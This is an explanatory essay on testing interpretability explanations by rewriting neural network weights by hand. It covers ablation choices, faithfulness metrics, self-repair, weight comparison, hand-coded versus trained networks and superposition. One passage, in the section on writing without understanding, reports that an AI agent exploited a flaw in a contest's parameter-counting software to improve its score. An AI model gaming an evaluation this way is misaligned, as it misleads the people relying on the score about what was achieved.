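Researchers ablate a part in several ways:

- Zero ablation sets its output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average output over some set of inputs.
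- Resample ablation uses its output from a different input.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant output gives the lowest loss.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least harm on average. They argue that replacing a part's output does two kinds of harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the harm the researcher wants to measure, but it can also pass a misleading or unfamiliar value to later layers, which causes damage unrelated to the part's importance. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the best constant, so any harm beyond that is of the second kind.

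In one much-studied task, the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or neuron layer on this task, optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the best constant, raised the loss by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. At the 11.1% ratio, a rewrite that adds 5% as much loss as zero ablation recovers 95% of the lost performance when scored against zero ablation, but only 55% when scored against the best constant. The best constant is a natural starting point for the scale because it is the best rewrite that someone with no theory of the component could supply.

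Gao and colleagues put a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. The resulting loss matched that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer to report the compute figure, because zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor replacement gets a high score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, still uses zero ablation.

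The score also becomes unreliable when the ablation barely raises the loss. If the ablated loss is 2.02 and the original 2.00, an error of 0.01 in measuring the rewrite's loss moves its score by 50 points. The gap can easily be this small on ordinary text, where a given circuit may matter for only a few tokens. The judge should therefore also test on inputs where the circuit matters.

### How far the set-up moves the score

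Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small for choosing the correct name from two. To score a circuit, researchers keep it and ablate the rest of the network, which is the reverse of the drop-in test. The original work measured how far the correct name's score exceeds the wrong one's, and reported that the circuit alone keeps 87% of the full network's margin.

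That figure was sensitive to the details of the measurement. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first.

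Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the full network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Adding up the leads first gives 5/5, or 100%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit's scores also varied widely across prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network's lead on those prompts was close to zero.

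Knowing a compiled network's program does not settle which set-up is right. Miller and colleagues looked at Tracr's network for the share of "x" tokens so far, where the attention head gets the tokens' positions directly from the input. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the head. Resampling leaves them unchanged, because position 3 is encoded the same way in every text. The connection that carries the positions therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation and used the tools to evaluate individual connections, all three circuit-finding tools they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

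Later work also shows that a circuit's score can depend on the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits found by swapping in values from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuits for one task had an accuracy of 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get by swapping in values from another input than by using the mean, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Since no choice is clearly correct, it is sensible to repeat the main result under a second ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does, and to publish the three raw losses so that others can calculate their own percentages.

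### When later layers make up for the damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer, and late neuron layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

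Compensation by the rest of the network can make a poor rewrite look good. If a part adds 1.0 to the right token's score and the rewrite adds nothing, the score would drop by 1.0 without compensation, but with 70% compensation it drops by only 0.3. Loss recovered partly corrects for this, because the network also compensates when the part is ablated. A rewrite that supplies half of the signal lowers the score by 0.15 and ablation lowers it by 0.3, so the rewrite still recovers 50%. The correction works only if compensation grows in proportion to the damage.

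There is some evidence that the rest of a network compensates for an ablation in proportion to its size. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for that judgment. The researchers reduced this signal in steps until it reached the value for the opposite answer, and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded. Of these, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The 52 also opposed it in the undamaged network and did so less as it weakened, so on this account the compensation comes from weaker opposition, and no repair mechanism switches on. The responses levelled off once the signal passed the value for the opposite answer, so an ablation far outside the normal range may not be compensated for proportionally.

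Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, got messier results when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation scales up everything left in it. Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the scaling rises by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% to this cause in their task, so its share seems to depend on the setting.

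Backup heads are harder to score. GPT-2 small has eight known ones, which take over the name task when the main heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing heads one at a time hardly distinguishes these eight from the rest, with a ranking score of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance. When the three main heads are removed first, the score rises to 0.94. A blank replacement for a backup head would therefore pass a drop-in test on the intact network, so the judge has to repeat the test with the main heads removed.

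Another precaution is to hold every later layer at its output from the original run, so that those layers can't compensate for the change. This measures only what the part adds directly to the answer, not its effects through later layers, so it can only supplement the ordinary test.

### Comparing the weights

A number-by-number comparison would reject good rewrites. Besides rotating the residual stream, three kinds of change leave a network's function intact:

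- Reordering neurons. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together, its place in the layer makes no difference.
- Rescaling a ReLU neuron. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. Any positive factor works.
- Rotating an attention head's inner space. Queries and keys affect the scores only through their dot products, which stay the same if one rotation *R* applies to both.

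The judge can pair each neuron in the rewrite with its closest match in the original, then compare the products of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The rescaling factor cancels in these products.

Rotating an attention head's internal space does not change its QK and OV matrices, just as rotating the residual stream does not change the products of weights along a path.

Suppose an attention head has a two-dimensional inner space and its query and key matrices are both the identity. Rotating both by 90 degrees changes every entry, and the cosine similarity between the old and new query matrices is 0, but the QK product is still the identity. This is why one compares the QK and OV products rather than the individual query, key, value and output matrices.

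The products are still written in the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary too. Multiplying by the token embeddings on both sides, as Huang and colleagues do in their exact translation, turns each QK matrix into a table of scores for token pairs. The judge can compare two such tables if the networks share a vocabulary. Adding the same number to all the scores in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so the judge should subtract each row's average first. The correlation between the two tables then shows whether the pattern matches, and the ratio of their magnitudes shows whether the strength does.

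A mismatch at this stage isn't always a fault, because some entries concern pairs of tokens that never occur together, and nothing in training determines their values.

### Keeping the rewrite honest

High scores mean little if the rewritten circuit's numbers came from the original. The best protection is to write the prediction down before measuring anything. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which neurons and directions to test, before running any experiment, and didn't revise the list, though they had first noticed the main neurons in the networks' activity. They fitted each line to the responses at three signal strengths, then tested two more and found that the lines were off by a median of 9% of the response range. They concede that the new strengths lay between the old ones, so the test shows that the responses are smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve.

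Next, the judge should count every number fitted to the original, including those that are easy to overlook. When Huang and colleagues replace a neuron layer with a simple function from their library, they also fit a matrix that translates the function's output into the layer's coordinates. For a network with 256 dimensions and a variable with 30 entries, this matrix adds 7,680 fitted numbers to one readable line, though later steps may simplify them away. The judge should also count choices, but they add less. Picking the five frequencies of the modular-addition transformer takes about 22 bits of information, less than one ordinary 32-bit weight.

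The count of fitted numbers needs a control, such as a rewrite based on a wrong theory with just as many fitted numbers. If the control scores as well, the score comes from the fitting, not the theory. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a similar control, comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets.

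Finally, the judge should keep back two sets of inputs, one that resembles the fitting data but shares no examples with it, and one that differs in kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed why the second is needed, using a small transformer trained on strings of nested brackets. When they simplified its second attention layer to four directions, the result made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version differed from it considerably. Another simplification, in which the attention head attends only to its top-scoring position, matched the original until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. They found similar gaps between simplified and original versions of larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

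### A checklist for the judge

- Before testing, write down the theory, the predicted weights or responses, and the score that would count as failure.
- List every number and choice taken from the original, and give a rival theory the same allowance.
- Report agreement next to the agreement expected by chance, and look separately at the original's mistakes.
- Compare the size of internal responses as well as their shape.
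- In the drop-in test, publish all three losses, use at least two ablations (one of them the best constant), and show the spread across inputs.
- Repeat the test with known backups removed and with later layers held fixed.
- Compare QK and OV products in terms of tokens and positions, and match neurons before comparing them.
- Save some inputs of a new kind for a single run at the end.

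## What a successful rewrite proves and what it does not

A rewrite can do well on every item of the judge's checklist: it repeats the original's mistakes, the rest of the network works with it in place, and its author fitted almost nothing to the trained weights. There are still reasons to doubt that the author understands the original, and some of the best come from philosophy and neuroscience.

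### How a network could work and how it does

Philosophers who study mechanisms, such as Carl Craver, distinguish how-possibly from how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation describes parts that could produce a behaviour, and a how-actually explanation describes the parts that do produce it. For example, a thermostat can sense temperature with a metal strip that bends or with an electronic sensor. Someone who builds a working thermostat with a strip has shown how a thermostat could work, but her explanation is true only of thermostats that contain a strip. Hand-written weights also start out as a how-possibly explanation. The clock and pizza algorithms both add perfectly, so someone who wrote weights for the clock would be wrong about a network that uses the pizza.

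In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg argued that inventing a mechanism is easier than analysing one. He imagined small carts with two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, and an onlooker might call it aggressive. Such a cart can be designed in a few minutes. Inferring its wiring from its movements is much harder, because many wirings produce the same movements, and Braitenberg thought people who try tend to guess something more complicated than the truth. Writing weights that do a task is invention in his sense, so further evidence is needed to show that a particular trained network does the task the same way.

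Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit one very small network. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that still compute XOR on their own. For each subnetwork, they found an average of about 536 ways to label every neuron as a logic gate so that the labels in one layer determine those in the next, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

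They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons whose activity could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They checked each match with the kind of swap that Gupta and colleagues used to build InterpBench. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers counted only the sparser ones. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that each did those layers' job perfectly.

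These numbers weaken explanations whose only support is that a subnetwork gets the task right. They are less of a problem for hand-written weights, because some of the ambiguity comes from turning numbers into yes-or-no labels. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four possible cases. It computes OR if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and AND if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Both labels can fit the network's behavior if other neurons supply whatever the next layer needs. Someone writing the weights can make the neuron add its inputs without choosing a label. If she took the OR label literally and wrote a neuron that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, comparing its activity with the original neuron's would expose the difference.

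The 85 subnetworks are harder to dismiss. If several parts of a network can each do the job, rewriting one of them describes one way that is enough to do it, but doesn't show how much the network relies on the others. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would settle such cases, since a competing explanation may need only one more neuron. They would rather require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

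They also consider that uniqueness may not matter as long as an explanation predicts behaviour and helps people control it. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and predict the same experimental results. This view is reasonable for explanations that agree everywhere. It is less helpful for predicting what a network will do on unusual inputs, where two explanations that fit all the tests so far may disagree.

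Having many candidates can also be useful. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, recommend studying the whole space of models that fit the data. For example, an astronomical number of possible molecular networks would produce the yeast cell-division cycle, but only 3% of them are more robust than the real one, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness. Someone who writes weights can compare candidates on a small scale by writing two or three circuits for the same task, finding inputs on which they differ, and testing the trained network on those inputs. The shifted-key and pointer versions of the induction circuit, for instance, differ on some inputs.

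To calculate their score for whether two networks share a program, Sun and Toneva make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check, for each network, whether its internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the other network. If the two networks work alike, the variant should win only about half the time. With two such comparisons in each of *n* rounds, and *s* wins for the variants in total, the score is

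$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

so it is 1 if the variants win half of the comparisons and 0 if they win all of them. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average within their families and 0.13 across them. This agrees with earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two families.

Scoring a rewrite against its original in the same way would test whether they share a method more directly than comparing their answers does. But the scoring requires knowing which parts of each network don't matter, so any mistake about the circuit carries over into the score. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2 scored 0.48 when Sun and Toneva compared how it does ordinary next-word prediction with how it labels parts of speech, and they used this comparison only as a baseline.

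Even a correct how-actually explanation may apply to just one network. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, examined 50 models of the fly's visual system that share the same wiring, based on maps of real fly brains, and were all trained to estimate motion in films. Dhawan switched off the output of two cell types that detect motion in real flies. In 40 of the models, the tested behaviour then stayed intact in at most two of eight film clips, but the other ten kept more of it. A search for a small set of cell types that preserves the motion detectors' tuning succeeded in only 25 of the models. So a rewrite that fits one of these models perfectly might fit another badly.

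### What a person can write and what training finds

Hand-written weights prove that a network of a certain design can carry out an algorithm, but training may never find it. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, studied this with a well-known mathematical game. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive next, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon chose 25 weights by hand for a network that computes one step. If *N* is the number of live neighbours and *c* is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the network computes

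$$f_1 = \max(0,\, N + \tfrac{c}{10} - 3), \quad f_2 = \max(0,\, N + c - 2), \quad y = \max(0,\, f_2 - 10 f_1)$$

and a last layer pushes *y* to almost exactly 0 or 1. The neuron $f_2$ responds when there are enough live cells, and $f_1$ vetoes the result when there are too many.

| Live neighbours | Cell now | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
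| 2 | alive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | dead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | alive | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

Of 64 networks with the same design as the hand-written one, each trained on a million random boards, only three (about 4.7%) learned the rule. Stacking two copies of the hand-written network predicts two steps ahead, but no trained network of that size learned to do so. More than half of the networks learned one step when they had three times as many neurons as necessary, and two steps when they had four times as many. For three to five steps, fewer than half learned even with 24 times as many.

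Successful training also depended on luck in the starting weights and on the training boards. Springer and Kenyon took a network that had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one of its starting weights, and retrained it from the altered weights. It failed about 20% of the time. Training on boards with 35% of the cells alive raised the success rate to 14%.

Later work has reduced this difficulty but not removed it. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that no minimal network learned three or more steps of the Game of Life. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that a single step is much easier to learn with a different activation function, the rule by which a neuron turns its total input into an output. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the usual ReLU neurons rather than from the game.

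AdderBoard, a contest that the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started in 2026, allows the same comparison for transformers. Entrants submit the smallest transformer they can that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. The code that runs the transformer must be generic, so that the algorithm is in the weights. Papailiopoulos ranks hand-coded and trained entries separately. He calls a hand-coded entry a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find the solution. In mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right.

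*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters. In March, Zarechnev estimated the minimum for hand-coded networks at 36 to 40 parameters, which made his network 1.43 times the size of the upper estimate. Compared with a hand-coded network of 10 parameters, it is 5.7 times as large. The size gap between hand-coded and trained networks therefore depends as much on the effort people have put into each as on training itself. It also depends on the contest's rules, which count shared weights once and exclude fixed position codes.

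The entries differ in method as well as in size. Several of the hand-coded ones pick the output digit with a parabola. If the network has computed the value *s*, it can give each digit *d* the score

$$2sd - d^2 = s^2 - (s-d)^2$$

which is highest for the digit closest to *s*. Zarechnev's network instead stores the digits as points along a 69-degree arc of a circle and picks the one that best matches its final vector. He imposed the circle after an earlier version, free to choose an ellipse, had ended up with one that was almost exactly round. He also reports that the way the network handles carries changed when he forced three of its matrices to share weights.

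A rewrite that starts from the task doesn't explain the trained network, but comparing the two can still be informative. If a trained circuit has fifty times as many weights as the best hand-written version, either most of its weights do nothing or it does something the rewrite leaves out, and the drop-in test can help determine which. Hand-written weights can also improve training. Zarechnev took an idea from a hand-coded adder, computing an attention head's queries by rotating its keys, and used 11 fewer parameters as a result.

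### Writing without understanding

The clean-room condition and a count of the fitted numbers guard against most cases in which the author merely copied or fitted the weights. Using a compiler is less suspicious. Someone who writes the three-line program for the share of "x" tokens may never look at an attention matrix, but she knows how the network gets its answer because she chose the method.

A successful rewrite is harder to judge when no person chose the method. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, gave the AdderBoard problem to an AI agent, which designed a transformer with only five parameters in an eight-minute run that cost $1.05. The word "designed" doesn't make clear whether the agent set the weights or trained them. The network passed all 10,010 test additions, and Ganesan can describe its parts, but a person could run such an agent and submit the result without knowing how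 it adds. In the next session, an agent exploited a weakness in the way the contest's software counts parameters. An author working towards a score may reach it in ways unrelated to what it was meant to measure.

A better check is to ask the author to predict the result of an experiment she hasn't run. Gao and Ganguli borrow this standard from Feynman, who held that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. By this standard, someone with a perfect simulation of a brain would not understand the brain if they could predict what it does only by running the simulation.

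One good question of this kind is why the first neuron in the Game of Life network gives the centre cell a weight of 1/10. Someone who copied the weights from Springer and Kenyon's appendix would pass every test of behaviour without knowing the answer. The weight keeps *y* at exactly 1 for every cell that should be alive, which matters when copies of the network are stacked. With a weight of 0, a live cell with three live neighbours gets a *y* of 2 instead of 1. A single step still comes out right, because the last layer turns both values into "alive", but a second copy stacked on the first counts that cell as two. A square of four live cells, which should never change, then dies in the second step, because each cell has the value 2 and so appears to have six live neighbours.

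Feeling that you understand a network is no substitute for testing your explanation of it. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) quotes Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She wants researchers to turn each explanation of a network into an experiment that could refute it. If the explanation fails that test, she writes, their methods have produced "a possible narrative, but not an accurate one".

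### Understanding without writing

The opposite objection is that the test demands too much. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They find this code much easier to understand than the trained network, which has millions of weights. They think that understanding such a network means knowing its architecture, training objective and learning rule, and they suspect the same is true of brains. On this account, nobody should expect to write the trained weights by hand, because most of them record details about the world that the network picked up from its data.

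Springer and Kenyon used their understanding of how training works to explain why training boards with about 35% live cells are best. They proposed that such boards often contain the patterns that decide whether a cell lives. But their 64 networks had the same architecture, objective, learning rule and training boards, and differed only in their random starting weights, yet three learned the rule and 61 did not. Someone who knew everything about the training setup could predict that roughly one network in twenty would succeed, but would have to test or study the individual networks to find out which. Predicting how a particular AI model will behave likewise requires testing or studying that model.

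Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger for weights that store facts. A network that knows the capitals of 200 countries has to contain something like a list of them, and writing out that list by hand would teach us nothing. But one can hope to write the mechanism that stores and looks up the entries. Lindsay similarly sees no guarantee that every trained network has a satisfying explanation, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity.

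A microprocessor is a useful test case because people designed it. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the chip of an early home computer, with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. When they removed one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games, such as Donkey Kong. Each of these transistors does a small, general job that happens to matter in only one game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

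Engineers understand this chip, although hardly any could draw all its transistors from memory. They know how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and registers, and how these carry out instructions. An engineer could design each level if given the one below. So her understanding includes the ability to write each part, and she lacks only the time to write them all. Olah's first criterion likewise requires a theory of every neuron that takes the previous layers as given.

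### What the test adds to prediction and ablation

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but not what the part does, as Jonas and Kording's transistor experiments illustrate. It can also miss a part's purpose entirely. If a researcher set the weight of 1/10 to zero in the one-step Game of Life network, its answers would not change, and she might conclude that the weight is useless. Accurate predictions don't reveal the method either, since the clock and pizza algorithms both perform modular addition but compute it differently.

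Writing the weights by hand makes a researcher decide what every part contributes, including the parts she never thought to test. Goldstein, for example, discovered only by running his transformer that its votes needed unequal weights. Researchers can also search a finished rewrite for odd failures, each of which is a prediction about the original that the rewrite's author had no reason to build in. If the original fails in the same places, the explanation is much more likely to describe how it actually works, rather than just one way it could work. Ablation is still necessary, because a rewrite that runs on its own doesn't show that the trained network uses the part it imitates.

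A failed rewrite is harder to interpret than a successful one. The curve detectors that Olah and Cammarata wrote handled colour and texture poorly, but the two had still learned something about how InceptionV1 detects curves. This weakness, like a failed drop-in test, shows where the theory is incomplete. A failure refutes the theory only if the rewrite gets the main behaviour wrong, but any failure refutes the claim to have fully reverse engineered the part. The most worrying case is an explanation too vague to derive any weights from, because no experiment could show that it is wrong.

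## How far the test has been taken beyond small circuits

Nobody has yet rewritten a large language model by hand. The table lists some of the larger sets of weights that people or programs have written without training, with two trained models for scale.

| Network | Parameters | Trained network it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel's transformer for "aabaab" | 344 | none |
| Hand-written version of InceptionV1's curve circuit | about 50,000 | InceptionV1 |
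| Gromov's formula for addition modulo 97 | 58,200 | networks of the same design |
| Language-task transformers written by AI agents (Mehta and colleagues) | about 190,000 | none |
| Largest compiled network in TracrBench | 2.7 million | none |
| *For scale:* GPT-2 small, 2019 | 124 million | |
| *For scale:* a large language model of 2026 | about 1 trillion | |

The larger entries contain less than their sizes suggest. All of Gromov's weights follow from one formula and 400 random phases. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 language-task transformers written by AI agents and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Only the curve circuit imitates part of a network that had learned from natural data, and a model with a trillion parameters is 20 million times as large as that circuit.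 Huang and colleagues' programs cover whole trained transformers, but only small ones, and many of the programs still contain trained matrices.

### English by hand

*Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a 2021 post on the LessWrong forum, describes an attempt to write transformers for English by hand. The programmer wanted to compete with a trained transformer of similar size, a goal that might take "several people-years of focused effort".

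The method resembles the hand-written induction circuit. Each word has a vector of named properties, so the vector for "ate" combines the verb *eat*, the past tense, and the facts that someone must do the eating and that something may be eaten. Each weight matrix is a short list of pairs of properties. In a network that rates a sentence's sentiment, for example, one unit fires only if a positive word follows an intensifier such as "very".

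The programmer got three kinds of network to work on small collections of sentences. One translated about 150 sentences from English into French, another classified a couple of hundred sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the third rated sentiment. The programmer had looked at the sentences while writing the rules, and warned that such networks do disproportionately well on examples their author has seen. None of the three predicts the next word of ordinary text, as a language model does. The programmer called the work unfinished, citing a demanding day job.

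AI agents have more time than people to write weights. The best sentiment network that Mehta and colleagues' agents wrote has one neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns. A second attention layer finds words such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence that follows them, and a last layer adds everything up. On three of four language tasks, networks of this kind did clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but they failed at recognising paraphrases.

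The agents' networks also show how language differs from arithmetic. On algorithmic tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 usually found a perfect solution early and spent the rest of its time shrinking it, from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average. The networks for language tasks stayed near 190,000 parameters. A programmer can look for a shorter way to write a correct algorithm, but can shorten a list of 1,515 patterns only by dropping some of them.

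### Stored facts

Much of a language model's knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, is also a list, and people and AI systems have already written mechanisms that store them. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a model consisting of a single table, which a language model filled in line by line rather than by training. The paper also mentions earlier work by Dugan and colleagues, who constructed neuron layers that store facts inside transformers.

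The contents of the table are the harder part. An author can take the capitals from an encyclopedia, but a trained model stores some correctly, a few incorrectly and others not at all, and the author can learn which only from the model itself. A table filled from the encyclopedia would be too accurate to imitate the model well. The author could fill it with the model's own answers instead, but that would be copying, even without looking at the weights.

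### Weights that reflect overlap

Even where a circuit does follow a short rule, superposition adds weights that have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose a network has to pass on three features using only two dimensions, and represents them as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. It writes the features into the plane with a matrix *W* and reads them out with its transpose. The combined weights between the features are

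$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task requires ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The −0.5 only reflects the angle between the arrows, though a researcher reading this matrix might conclude that each feature inhibits the other two. If one feature is active, a ReLU at the output sets the two negative values to zero and the answer is exactly right, but if two are active, each comes out at only 0.5.

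Anthropic researchers call such entries interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the weights the task required were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. A theory of the task can therefore predict only the required weights.

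Olah and his co-authors considered two ways to define interference. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal network would have if every feature had its own dimension. The other counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss. Ignoring small weights is not enough to remove interference, because real and interference weights overlapped in size in a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Both definitions also take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features, fewer than Anthropic already extracts from its models, have 100 trillion possible connections. They asked readers to treat all of this as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

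### Many weights that each help a little

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made the same measurements in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices out into virtual weights, the direct effects of one token, position or feature on another. For the neuron layer, they used features from an auxiliary network trained to imitate the layer. This produced about 331 million virtual weights.

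The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting a final E after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other paths nearly always outweigh it. Someone trying to explain every large weight would look for a reason for this one and find none.

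Large weights can mislead in other ways too. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest input weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant. Turner and colleagues saw only after ranking the weights by their effect on the model's output that the feature depends on negative weights from other kinds of white space, which stop it from firing on that white space.

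Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves far too many weights to explain one by one. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped the model on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the total benefit comes from 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, and 99% from 13.6%, about 45 million. These figures are for a single layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

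A rewrite based on a few clear rules would therefore lose some accuracy in many places, and no single missing weight would explain the loss. The curve circuit has a similar long tail of small connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units causes the problem. A model that needs a separate weight for each pair of tokens might need far fewer if its units were groups such as "tokens that end a word". They have not found such units yet.

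### Writing weights that are in superposition

Compiled and hand-written networks usually avoid superposition by giving each feature its own coordinate, but they don't have to. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how to write weights for a network that computes far more features than it has neurons. The basic task is to take many yes-or-no inputs and determine, for every pair, whether both are on.

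For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input at random with a probability of one in ten. Every connection has a weight of 1, and each neuron subtracts 1 from its total, so it outputs 0 if only one of its inputs is on and 1 if two are. Any two inputs share about 100 neurons. To check whether both inputs in a pair are on, the next layer averages the outputs of the neurons they share.

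- If both inputs of the pair are on, all 100 neurons output at least 1. A third active input reaches about ten of them and raises the average to 1.1.
- If only one input of the pair is on, together with one unrelated input, about ten of the 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 0.1.

A threshold of one half separates these cases. There are 499,500 pairs, so each neuron helps answer about 5,000 questions. The scheme fails if many inputs are on at once, because the unrelated ones add up. Hänni and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed grows as the two-thirds power of the number of inputs, so a large enough network needs fewer neurons than it has inputs.

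Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from pairs of inputs to whole small networks, which they packed into one large network. The number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a model with a trillion parameters would have room for about 20 million circuits the size of the curve circuit, as long as only a few are active at any time.

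These constructions show that a person can write weights in superposition by designing small circuits and using a script to scatter them across the neurons. The result would look like noise to anyone without the script. Imitating a trained network this way is much harder, because different random connections could do the task equally well, and a theory of the task can't predict which ones training produced. To compare a rewrite with the original, a researcher would first have to unpack the circuits of both, which for a trained network is the unsolved problem that Turner and colleagues ran into.

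### Replacing one head with a rule

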